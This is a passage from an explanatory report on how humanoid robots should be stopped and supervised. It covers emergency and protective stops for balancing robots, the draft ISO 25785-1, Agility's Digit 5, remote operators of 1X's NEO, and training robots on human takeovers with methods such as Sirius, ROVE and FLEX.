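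Prather and Keller note that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, and that a moving humanoid may have to break this rule to stop at all. It might need to throw out an arm or take another step to regain its balance, and either could hit someone. They also doubt that the usual measure of a safety function, the number of dangerous failures per hour, fits this case. It suits a relay that wears out, but a robot can lose its balance with every component working, because the floor is wet or someone bumps into it. They suggest counting how often the manoeuvre succeeds in realistic conditions, though no standard test for this existed when they wrote.

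The report's chapter on people and robots is based on weaker evidence. The group collected 50 responses from specialists and laypeople to a survey of 12 open questions, and drew on 12 interviews with non-engineers in the United States. The interviews were mostly about what people expect of a robot in daily life, so most of the material on stopping comes from the survey. The report doesn't give the number of respondents who made each point. The chapter shows what a few dozen interested people thought worth raising, but some of it is still useful.

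Respondents wanted several levels of stop, from immediate removal of power to controlled stops, including a return to a safe state. They wanted both the robot and a person to be able to trigger stops. However, a frightened person will not pause to choose among several levels. ISO 13850's requirement for a single action suggests that the person should have one button, and that the designer should decide in advance what it does.

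### The button on the robot's chest

Nobody has to search for a stop button on the robot's body. But Prather and Keller object that a person has to approach and touch the robot when it may be least safe to do so, and that not everyone is physically able to. To press a button on the chest, someone has to stand within arm's length, perhaps 70 cm away, which is well within the 163 cm that the robot can reach by toppling, according to the fall calculation. If the button cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person who pressed it.

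A wireless button avoids this but creates another risk. Wireless emergency stops are normally fail-safe, so the machine halts if the signal disappears. A patch of bad reception delays a wheeled cart by a few minutes, but it could make a biped fall.

By its third generation, the humanoid Digit had only a remote emergency stop as a safety function, according to *Built for the Real World* by its American maker, Agility Robotics. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. When that controller had trouble communicating with the robot, the robot fell, a risk the company had not accounted for. The company next put a safety controller on board, a small industrial computer that can step in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*,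 the motors keep their power after someone presses the button until the robot can stop without falling over.

The remote stop button has since returned as an extra safeguard. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a human manager stop the newest Digit from a distance. The manager can stay outside the fall zone but has to be watching the right robot, and the person in danger may be someone else who has no pendant.

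Prather and Keller base the supervisor's role on how predictable the setting is. Where routines are fixed and people rarely come by, the supervisor can mostly monitor, check the robot from time to time and step in when something unexpected happens. Where people come and go and the tasks are new, the supervisor needs a hands-on role: following the surroundings remotely, diagnosing problems quickly, overriding the robot and talking to the people near it. They warn that this can overload the supervisor. The role is also most demanding where a fall would do the most harm, and no supervisor can react in time to stop a fall that lasts a little over a second. The supervisor can act earlier, though, for instance by slowing the robot down or keeping it out of a crowded aisle.

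### The planned standard for balancing robots

Engineers who want to know which stop a humanoid should have are waiting for ISO 25785-1. BSI, the British standards body, presents the proposal for it as a response to a gap in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, the one for industrial robots (ISO 10218) doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the one for personal care robots (ISO 13482) doesn't cover factories. Agility proposed the new standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Manufacturers normally help write standards, since few others know the machines as well, but this gives companies with robots to sell a large say in what counts as safe.

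The project was a working draft in June 2025 and had become a committee draft by late 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it at stage 30.20, which means committee members are being consulted on the text. A wider enquiry and a vote normally follow, so publication is probably at least a year away. According to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard began in March 2026.

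ISO's public summary of its draft standard defines these robots as ones that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The standard is meant to cover all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, which for these robots must include falling after a stop. The summary contains no requirements for stops, including their category, the time allowed or the robot's final pose. The committee can still change the draft, so nobody can yet certify a humanoid's emergency stop against it.

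The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover homes, shops or theme parks, although public venues accounted for much of the growth in humanoid shipments in 2026. It also will not cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid that a person steers all day would be excluded even in a factory. A second part, on how to integrate robots into a workplace, is planned.

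Other standards in preparation will not fill this gap soon. ISO notes that a separate draft for industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots because ISO 25785-1 is supposed to cover them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China's industry ministry sought comments on a plan to write at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, with safety among the topics. Manufacturers who want to sell bipeds in 2027 therefore have to decide for themselves how the robots should stop and persuade a certifier that their method is good enough.

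### A humanoid that sits down when people come near

Agility has its robot lower itself before anyone needs to press an emergency stop. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which can work near people without a physical barrier, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). All earlier Digits had to stay behind a barrier. A company executive complained that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

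Digit 5 reacts when it detects a person, using vision-based sensors and an onboard NVIDIA chip that processes their data. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Agility as saying that the robot responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The response depends on the kind of human presence the system detects. In the company's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves.

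This is a protective stop, so no person has to decide anything. Sitting down also avoids the problem with the stop categories. A robot that is low and well supported can lose power without falling far, so it can be safe at the end of a category 1 stop. Even if the robot then tipped over, lowering the average humanoid's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 m would cut the energy of the fall from about 580 joules to 260.

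In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that a robot coming down an aisle first has to recognise that it is facing a human and not a stone pillar, and then "power off parts of it". A humanoid could in principle switch off its arms while its legs keep it balanced, which would protect people from a swinging hand but not from a fall.

Neither account of the launch gives the distance at which Digit 5 reacts or the time it takes to sit down, and these two numbers decide whether the behaviour protects anyone. Suppose the robot is standing still and needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and 1.5 seconds to lower itself. ISO 13855, the standard for working out safe distances from machinery, uses 1.6 metres per second for a person who walks towards a hazard. In 1.8 seconds the person covers 2.9 metres. If the person should not be inside the fall zone until the robot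 is down, the robot has to detect them at

1.6 × 1.8 + 1.63 ≈ 4.5 metres

That requirement is easy to meet in an open hall but may be impossible to meet at a corner. Someone who comes into view 3 metres away would enter the fall zone after 0.86 seconds, when the robot was just over a third of the way down. They would not be harmed as long as the robot kept its balance during the descent, but their safety would depend on the balance controller, as it did before the robot detected them. A robot could also slow down before blind corners or use cameras mounted in the building. Koetsier mentions that Agility's partnership with FORT includes systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide.

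Certification was still to come in June, when Quartz (2026) reported that Agility and NVIDIA planned to put Digit through NVIDIA's inspection lab. The lab would confirm that the robot's software, AI and cybersecurity conformed to standards including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, the main ones for safety-related control systems. Only after that would the companies seek final certification from a third party. These standards cover how reliably a safety function works, not whether sitting down is the right thing for the robot to do. Accounts of the September launch describe what Digit 5 is designed to do and mention no completed certificate. The robot is due to ship in 2027.

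Agility has more than 65,000 hours of operating experience at customers' sites. An earlier Digit already had a safety controller that met performance level d, according to Automation World. Under ISO 13849, this level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and 65,000 hours are too few to confirm such a low rate. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the true rate could be as high as one in about 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence, or about 46 times the limit. The earlier Digits also worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how well a new system detects people walking around the robot.

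The video also warrants caution. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that a polished demonstration shows what a robot does in ideal conditions but nothing about the rare, ambiguous situations in which people get hurt. In a warehouse, these might include a worker crouching behind a pallet or carrying a box that hides their upper body. Agility would need to publish how often the system misses such people, and how often it makes the robot sit down after mistaking a coat on a hook for a person, before outsiders could judge it.

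### What a protective stop cannot decide

A working protective stop is better than a person with a button at handling the hazard it is built for. It doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, and it also protects someone who has their back to the robot. Of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, having enough time is the one that people near a moving machine most often fail to meet, and the protective stop avoids this problem because it doesn't need a person to act.

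But it responds only to what its designers programmed it to detect. Digit 5 can detect that a person is close, but it cannot tell from this that it is loading the wrong parts or that the bin it is about to lift is cracked. A worker who sees the crack from ten metres away needs a way to stop the robot from there. Without one, the worker would have to walk up to the robot to trigger a stop, then wait for it to sit.

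Under ISO 10218, a person has to reset an emergency stop by hand, but a protective stop may reset automatically once its cause has gone. Automatic resets suit a busy aisle, where a robot that needed a manual reset every time someone passed would get little done. However, the robot may also get up and resume a task that somebody was walking over to question. A worker who wants it to stay down has to use the emergency stop, and needs to know that a sitting robot may still be on, because it may look the same as one that is switched off.

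Sitting down can be the wrong response, too. A robot that sits while holding a heavy bin may lower it onto someone's foot, and one that sits in a doorway can block the way out. Designers can write exceptions for the cases they anticipate, but for the others, someone on site needs to be able to move the robot as well as stop it. Moving a 66 kg robot without working motors may take two people and a trolley.

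A protective stop still depends on human decisions. Someone at the manufacturer or the warehouse chose how close a person can get before the robot reacts, how fast it may approach a corner and whether it gets up by itself. They had time to think, but they made those choices months before the robot met the person now in the aisle. That person can see what is happening but usually cannot change the settings. ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, never a replacement for them. On a humanoid, those safeguards should not replace the emergency stop either. The robot should sit down by itself when someone comes too near, and a person outside the fall zone should still be able to make it sit down, and keep it there, for their own reasons.

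## Home humanoids with remote operators

The person who remotely controls a home humanoid may work for the company that built it, whereas a warehouse manager who stops a humanoid remotely normally works for the business that uses it. 1X, a Californian company, is taking orders for a home humanoid named NEO. For chores NEO hasn't learned, 1X plans to have one of its own operators control the robot remotely, using its cameras to see. The owner, the operator and the manufacturer would then share control of the robot, in a house where other people may live too.

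NEO is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg, less than half as much as the average humanoid in Prather and Keller's report. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers reserved 10,000 in the first five days.

### What NEO does alone

The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), says the robot should be able to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night by itself from the first day. The owner can start a chore by speaking or pressing a button, or set a time for a list of chores. For a chore NEO hasn't learned, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives laundry as an example. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests as a rule of thumb that a task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot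 alone.

1X says that the Expert will "remotely supervise" the robot, which suggests a person on the loop. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tested NEO in October 2025, an operator in another room of the building moved the robot using a VR headset and hand controllers, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). DroneXL (2025) reported that every task required this teleoperation.

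1X's launch video was more mixed. The reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that the company labelled two scenes as autonomous, one with the door and one with the dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that everything the video presented as AI was fully autonomous. Both accounts can be true, since a robot may complete a chosen scene alone and still need a person for tasks a reporter requests.

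### How an owner agrees to a session

The owner must actively consent each time an Expert connects, according to AiNews. During the session, the lights in NEO's ear rings change colour to show that a person is in control. The owner can end the session at any time.

Owners can also set limits in advance. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, owners list the harder tasks they want operators to do and choose the time slots for them. Owners can keep NEO out of parts of the home, and the system may be able to blur people in the operator's view. Robots in Life's *1X NEO*, an entry in an unofficial directory and so a weaker source, adds that owners can block remote control at certain times and that the system masks private conversations.

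Some of these limits protect less than they seem to. A robot barred from the bedroom can still see into it from the hallway. An owner who approves the same laundry session every Tuesday may start approving it without thinking, as users of coding agents do.

Consent also comes from only one person, although the cameras record everyone. A partner, a child or a visiting plumber may not know what the coloured lights mean, and someone behind the robot may not see them. Dar Sleeper, 1X's head of product and design, who lives with a NEO, told Koetsier in *Neo humanoid robot* that having new people over was "probably the weirdest thing" about it. A spoken announcement at the start of each session would reach more people than a light.

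### Where NEO stands in late 2026

At the launch, 1X promised the first deliveries in 2026. In April it told customers that some would get their robots that year and others later. The robots then leaving the factory were going first to its own staff for testing at home. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", and the chief executive's promise of deliveries in 2026 was unfulfilled. The evidence about remote sessions therefore comes mostly from the company's plans, demonstrations and employees. Unlike most customers, employees can complain to a colleague if they dislike what an operator is doing, and they probably understand the robot's lights.

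It is hard to tell how much of the work has moved from people to software. In October 2025 Børnich hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous" robot in 2026. In January 1X announced that NEO was starting to learn on its own. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported in February that NEO still needed help. In May Sleeper told Koetsier that doing the laundry from start to finish was "super hard" and compared the likely wait to the wait for self-driving cars. Sleeper was more hopeful about smaller jobs, such as putting away a sweatshirt, a pair of shoes or a blanket. By July NEO had new hands that could sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

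In June the product page used the same words as 1X had when it opened orders, saying that NEO does what it knows autonomously and an Expert does the rest. That description would be accurate whether Experts did nine chores in ten or one in ten. Buyers could judge progress from the weekly hours of remote control per robot or the share of chores NEO finishes without a person, but neither the launch nor the factory announcement gives such a figure.

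### Three parties and three powers

| | Start | Modify | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Requests a chore, books and approves a session | Edits the task list, sets areas and times, or pilots the robot by app or VR headset | Ends the session |
| Remote operator | Begins each movement once the owner has approved the session | Steers the robot throughout the session | Stops moving it, or hands back control |
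| Manufacturer | Decides which chores the robot attempts alone and when operators are available | Updates the software and retrains the model | Can program the robot to refuse a task, or withdraw the service |

The manufacturer's row is partly inferred from the fact that 1X writes the software and supplies the operators. The manufacturer acts earlier than the other two parties, often months before a session, and its choices determine whether anyone else's command reaches the motors. If the software gives the operator's hand controllers priority over the robot's microphones, the owner's right to interrupt is weaker than the table suggests.

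The operator and the owner also know different things. For example, the operator sees exactly where the robot's fingers are, but only the owner knows that the vase on the shelf is an heirloom, and the owner might not notice the robot's elbow moving towards it. The operator would protect the vase better by asking the owner before reaching past it than by following a general instruction to be careful.

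1X says that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world, so an owner at work could be steering it around a kitchen where someone else is cooking. If the cook says "stop", the command comes from someone who is in the robot's path but doesn't own it.

### When the owner says "stop" and the operator is busy

Suppose a remote operator is using a robot to lift a stack of plates out of the dishwasher when the owner sees a toddler crawl up behind the robot. The owner says "stop". The robot's own speech software can act on the command, the operator can act on it, or the command can end the session.

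The robot's software could respond the fastest. If it detects the word "stop" in 0.3 seconds and the hands are moving at 0.5 m/s, they travel 15 cm before they begin to brake. However, Jang and colleagues say that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it and responds only when appropriate. That suits a household where people talk to each other all day, but the robot might ignore a shouted "stop" if its software classifies the word as meant for a child.

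Stopping the robot through the operator takes longer. If the sound needs 0.1 seconds to arrive, the operator 0.5 seconds to understand and react, and the command another 0.1 seconds to return, the hands travel 35 cm in those 0.7 seconds. A system that masks private conversations could also mask the owner's warning, and one that blurs people could hide which way the toddler is crawling. A privacy filter for a remotely controlled robot needs to let through the word "stop" and the outline of a body.

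An operator who does hear might have a good reason to delay, such as judging that putting the plates on the counter is safer than freezing with the stack tilted. But the owner can see what is behind the robot and the operator can't, so the robot should stop moving its arms and feet before the two discuss it.

If the owner ends the session instead, the operator loses control, but somebody still has to decide what the robot does with the plates. It could hold them, put them down or, since NEO works autonomously by default, try to finish unloading the dishwasher. An owner who wanted the robot to keep still would be alarmed to see it carry on without the operator. It would be worse if the robot lost its balance. Although NEO has a soft covering, it would be carrying hard plates, and a 30 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.92 m above the floor would release about 270 joules in a fall.

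1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not cover remote sessions or specify whose command prevails. Buyers must also accept separate terms of sale, which 1X presents at purchase. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers data from the company's website, not from the robot's cameras. The assurance that owners can end a session at any time comes closest to a rule. It allows the owner to remove the operator, but does not specify how quickly the robot must stop moving or whether a spoken command is enough.

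EU machinery law requires that, on a machine with several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. Under that principle, a remote operator could lock out the owner's steering but not the owner's stop control. The law leaves open whether a spoken command counts as a stop control, and it doesn't bind 1X in the United States, where the company plans its first deliveries. The draft standard for balancing robots excludes homes.

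Without waiting for a standard, 1X could adopt a rule that anyone near the robot can stop it, by voice or by hand. Software on the robot would obey without asking the operator, so nobody would have to persuade a remote stranger first. The operator could then propose a next step, such as lowering the plates, but would need fresh approval from the owner before moving anything. The rule would cause some pointless interruptions, and children might shout "stop" for fun. It also would not settle who pays for any broken plates.

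### Why the operator cannot keep the robot upright

The *Journal*'s operator was in the same building as the robot. An Expert could be thousands of kilometres from a customer's home, which would delay the video and commands. A delay makes it awkward to move the robot's hands remotely and impossible to control its balance.

Engineers describe a robot's balance with the capture point, the place on the floor where it would have to put its weight to come to rest. For a robot standing still, this point lies between its feet. If someone nudges the robot so that its body moves forward at speed *v*, the capture point jumps ahead of the ankles and keeps moving away until something corrects it. In the simplest model, with the body's mass at height *h*, its distance after *t* seconds is

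*d* = *v* · *τ* · e^(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(*h*/*g*)

For a robot of NEO's height, *h* is about 0.92 m and *τ* is 0.306 seconds. A gentle nudge that sets the body moving at 0.2 m/s immediately puts the capture point 6 cm ahead of the ankles. If the foot extends 10 cm in front of the ankle, the point passes the toes after 0.15 seconds. The robot can recover until then by pressing down with the front of its feet, but after that it has to take a step.

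An operator who takes a quarter of a second to react would miss that deadline even with a perfect connection. If the video and the command take another 0.2 seconds to travel, the correction arrives when the capture point is 27 cm ahead and still accelerating. The operator also doesn't feel the nudge and only sees the picture begin to tilt.

The operator therefore sends targets, such as where the hands should go, and leaves balance to the whole-body controller on the robot. 1X says NEO's onboard computer runs "safety-critical functions", perception and decision-making without heavy use of the cloud. When the network is slow or down, a robot like this must at least keep its balance, limit the force of its arms, react to a person who comes too near and obey a local stop command.

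When an operator controls the robot's hands, delay mainly slows the work. In the 1960s, William Ferrell at MIT found that people who control a distant arm through a long delay move it a little, wait to see the result, then move it again. This is tolerable for folding towels but too slow for catching a glass that has begun to slip, so the robot's fingers need to tighten by themselves.

The robot also needs a plan for a lost connection. Unlike IHMC's door-opening robots, a teleoperated robot may have no stored list of actions to follow. Only the operator knows whether the hand was reaching for a plate or a cupboard, so the robot's best option may be to hold still and then lower whatever it is carrying.

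### The Optimus fall in Miami

People in the same room as a humanoid often can't tell whether anyone is controlling it. In December 2025, Tesla held an event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized", where its Optimus humanoid handed out bottles of water. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, describes a video posted to Reddit in which the robot knocks some bottles off a desk, raises both hands towards its head and falls over backwards.

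The gesture looked like someone pulling off a VR headset, and viewers speculated that a remote operator had removed theirs while still connected to the robot. Tesla's history made this plausible. At its 2024 robotaxi event, people had apparently controlled some of the Optimus robots remotely, which the company had not advertised, and at least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. But Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that what happened in Miami is unknown, and Tesla did not immediately respond to his request for comment. Elon Musk had said in October that nobody was controlling Optimus during its kung fu demonstrations, but he was talking about other occasions.

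The gesture doesn't prove that a person was controlling the robot. Tesla has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and VR headsets. If some recordings ended with a worker taking off the headset, a model trained on them could have learned the movement and repeated it with nobody connected. A robot that is losing its balance may also throw up its arms. The simplest explanation is that an operator took off a headset, but only Tesla's control records could confirm it. Even if a person was in control, the fall points to a fault on the robot, because its balance software should have coped with an operator suddenly raising both arms.

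How a guest should act near the robot depends on whether a person or a learned model is controlling it. A person may understand a raised hand or a frightened face, while a model may respond only to commands it was trained on. A guest who believes a trained operator is watching may also stand closer than they would to an autonomous robot.

### How makers label autonomy

Makers' videos do little to clear up the confusion. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers for any statement, in the video or on the maker's page, that the robot was acting by itself.

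| Label | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 3 | Figure |
| Partly labelled | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Not stated | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1 | 1X |

None of the videos indicated when a person was steering. Token Runner points out that a label records what the maker claims, not what the robot did. With only ten videos, six of them from two companies, the proportions can't be extended to the industry. The 1X video went unchecked because it had no captions, though Børnich says that its autonomous scenes carry on-screen text. A missing label doesn't imply that a person was secretly steering. Unitree has marked other posts "Fully Autonomous" but left the label off this launch.

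Even when a video is accurately labeled "autonomous", someone may have chosen the task, arranged the objects and filmed twenty attempts. It would be more informative if makers stated who controlled each scene, how many attempts they made and how often a person stepped in. Figure does something similar in its tests, counting an attempt as a failure if a human has to intervene for safety. By that measure, its newest model succeeded 56% of the time in 30 homes that were new to it, compared with 9% without a new kind of pretraining on human video.

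### What owners gain and give up

Figure's result is also a good argument for remote operators. If one of the more capable humanoids fails in 44% of attempts in an unfamiliar home, someone has to finish the work, and owners who bought a robot to save time would rather not do it themselves. A remote operator can also help people who are physically unable to rescue a stuck robot. Token Runner reports that the chief executive of Zeroth, another robot maker, considers teleoperation in the home necessary for safety. An article in The Robot Report suggests that 1X should sell remote work as the product, with human operators supplying the intelligence for robots in homes, hotels and care facilities. It adds that 1X would have to be upfront about when a person is in control.

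Each remote session gives 1X training data by recording what the cameras saw and how a skilled person moved the robot in response. The company also has a financial reason to rely less on operators. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, 1X would need 250 full-time operators, unless one operator could look after several robots at once.

The owner gives up some privacy in return for the help. In an informal poll of 870 people by TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 340 thought that a robot learning from data in their home sounded awful and a total breach of privacy, 48 were happy with it, and 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. The respondents were followers of a technology site who chose to answer, so the poll is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. A human cleaner is also a stranger in the house, but the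 household can see them and they don't usually record the visit. Any robot that takes commands over the internet also needs protection against intruders who might take control of it.

1X says that it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO, that it doesn't sell the data or build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out. Opting out of training doesn't stop an operator from seeing the home during a session, so owners have to decide about training and remote access separately. An owner can end a session partway through a task, but the timing of the training decision matters more. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer whom TechRadar consulted, warns that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". By the time an owner objects, the model may already be running in other people's homes.

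## Taking over from a learning robot and supervising several at once

When a remote operator takes over from a robot, the recording shows what a capable person did at the point where the robot failed. Several research groups train robots on these recordings so that the robots repeat fewer mistakes and need less help. If this works, a person who used to watch one robot will have spare time, and an employer will want them to supervise more robots. The supervisor then sees less of each robot and takes longer to respond when one needs help.

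### How Sirius learns from a takeover

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, a robot arm with software named Sirius. A person first demonstrates the task 30 to 80 times by remote control, and the arm learns a rough version of it. The arm then works by itself while the person watches. When it makes a mistake or seems about to, the person steers it with a SpaceMouse, a knob they push and twist to move the arm. When they let go, the arm continues on its own. The software retrains on the recordings while the arm keeps working, and the arm uses the new version in the next round.

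The person and the arm never share a movement. In a situation *s*, the probability of an action *a* is

*π*(*a* | *s*) = *I*(*s*) · *π*_human(*a* | *s*) + (1 − *I*(*s*)) · *π*_robot(*a* | *s*)

where *I* is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. The formula resembles the one for shared control of a drill, but there the person's share could take any value between 0 and 1.

Sirius doesn't treat all recorded moments as equally good examples. It sorts them into four classes and gives each moment the weight

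*w* = *P**(class) / *P*(class)

where *P* is the class's share of the recordings and *P** is the share the researchers want it to have in training. The network then learns to make the recorded actions more probable, and actions with larger weights count for more. Liu and colleagues set the share of takeovers to one half. The robot's actions just before a takeover get a share of zero, because the person presumably stepped in for a reason. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's other actions get what remains. With invented but plausible shares, the weights come out as follows.

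| Class | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight of each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 15% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |

In this example, a moment of human control counts almost six times as much as a moment when the robot worked unaided. The weight on human control grows as the robot improves. If takeovers fall to 1% of the recordings, each moment of human control has a weight of 50, so one clumsy takeover can strongly affect what the robot learns.

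"Just before" means the last 15 actions, or about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time to a mistake. The cut is approximate, so if the operator takes four seconds to react, the first two seconds of the mistake stay in the training data as good behaviour. The software also discards two seconds in which the robot did nothing wrong if a nervous operator steps in early.

### What the operator still had to do

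The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a wrench on a hook, and two on a physical arm, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods into a drawer. The arm completed every task when an operator could step in to help. Working alone, it improved over three rounds of retraining. Its success rate without help was higher than that of the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the physical arm, where each method had 32 trials.

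The share of time that the person spent in control fell over the rounds in all four tasks. By the third round of the gear task, the arm needed very little help, and the remaining takeovers were shorter. However, the operator still had to watch constantly, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure leaves out the mental effort of watching. Each round lasted until the takeovers amounted to a third of the original demonstrations, so as the robot improved, rounds ran longer and the operator spent more time watching for the same amount of steering.

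Only one operator took part in each task, so the results also reflect that person's skill and caution.

Recordings with many takeovers were the most useful. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 attempts and discarded those with the fewest takeovers first. On the simulated tasks, the arm learned at least as well as it did from all the recordings (more than 3,000 attempts for the nut task), with half as much training. When they discarded the attempts with the most takeovers instead, it did worse. A company that uses this method has a reason to value its operators' corrections, but it will get fewer new ones as the robot improves.

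### Why takeovers are harder on a humanoid

An operator can take over an arm with a gripper almost instantly, but has to match a humanoid's whole-body posture before taking over. *ROVE* (2026), from the Chinese electric-car maker XPENG and several universities, describes the procedure on the company's IRON humanoid. A supervisor who spots trouble pauses the commands from the robot's VLA. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset and tracked by a motion-capture system, copies the robot's posture down to the fingers. The supervisor then switches control to that person, and a filter smooths out any remaining difference so that the joints don't jerk. This takes two people for one robot, and the robot has to be able to wait safely in the meantime. IRON could do so beside a toaster, but the procedure wouldn't work for a robot that has begun to topple.

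Even skilled operators hesitated at first when they took over, pulled the hand back or needed time to get used to the robot's position. The researchers call this the adaptation stage. A robot that copies everything the operator does also copies the hesitation. Training the robot with HG-DAgger, an established method that imitates takeovers directly, made it hesitant, and it did worse than the version trained only on demonstrations.

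ROVE instead trains a second network to estimate how well the task is going at each moment. Each step subtracts one point, and a failure or the end of the adaptation stage subtracts 500. A moment 100 steps before a successful finish therefore scores about −100. A moment 30 steps before the end of the adaptation stage and 130 before the finish scores about −630, even though the operator eventually succeeded. The robot then learns to prefer actions that this network rates as progress. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. The robot still failed at the whiteboard one time in five, so someone would have to stay close by.

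In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the operator presses a foot pedal to take over, then moves the robot's arm with a SpaceMouse and its hand with a sensor glove. The first command to the hand equals its current pose, and later commands add only the glove's movement since the takeover, so the fingers don't jump to match the operator's own. The system also records when the operator uses the pedal and trains a network to predict it, so the robot learns to avoid situations in which a person would probably step in. The timing of takeovers is useful information that a recording of the correction alone doesn't contain. However, an operator who presses the pedal for an unrelated reason also teaches the robot to avoid something harmless.

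*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) lets the operator choose between a full takeover and a "copilot" mode, in which the model keeps controlling the robot and the operator's movements make small corrections. Separate settings for the arm and the hand determine how much control the operator has over each. An operator could in principle adjust a grip while the model keeps guiding the arm, which avoids some of the disruption of a full takeover.

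### Correcting the reason as well as the movement

A takeover shows the robot a better movement but not the reason for it. If an operator steers a cup of coffee around a laptop, the robot might learn to avoid laptops, to avoid that corner of the table or to take longer routes. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that uses sentences to determine which of these the person meant. The developers had people type their corrections, but the method could also take text from speech recognition.

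The robot rates a path *τ* with the formula

*R*(*τ*) = *θ* · *Φ*(*τ*)

where *Φ* is a list of features, such as the path's length and its distance from the laptop, and *θ* is a list of weights that determine how much each feature matters. If the laptop isn't on the list, no choice of weights will make the robot avoid it. Suppose a direct path is 1 metre long and passes over the laptop, while a detour is 1.3 metres long. A robot that only subtracts a point per metre prefers the direct path, with a score of −1 against −1.3. If the laptop becomes a feature that costs two points, the direct path falls to −3 and the robot takes the detour.

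When a person writes "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model edits the list of features in three steps. It adds the laptop if nothing on the list covers it, broadens "laptop" to "electronics" if that seems to be what the person meant, and removes features that no longer matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. The robot learns the feature weights separately, from demonstrations.

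In seven simple navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 means the best possible path. A language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored between 0.64 and 0.99. Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm in five stages per task, and the developers changed the objects around the arm between stages. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than a rival method that only added features, including on how well it understood their intentions. They watched a simulation because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically. The developers tested the participants' corrections on data from a physical arm only afterwards.

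The corrections came between runs, so the operator can use FLEX to change the next coffee delivery but not the current one. FLEX also uses sentences only to edit features, so it ignores requests about degree, such as "Stay even further away from the laptop", which would require changing a weight. It relies on the language model's common sense to generalize from laptops to electronics, and the developers say this fails for unusual preferences. If an owner wants the robot to avoid one particular laptop because it holds their thesis, the robot might also start taking long detours around every phone in the house. People would notice this sooner if the robot showed them the edited list of features before using it.

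### Learning from a whole fleet

A single robot rarely fails in enough ways to learn much from its own experience, so companies pool the experience of many. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot restocked shelves, made tea and packed shoes while a central computer updated the model they all used. People stepped in when they judged that a robot needed correcting. Over four hours, the fleet collected about 60 hours of data, and the shared model reached an average score of 95% across eight tasks. The four long tasks, which took three to five minutes each, were scored by averaging the marks for each step, with half marks for a step that needed one retry. The shared model averaged 91% on those four tasks, compared with 68% for a model trained only on demonstrations.

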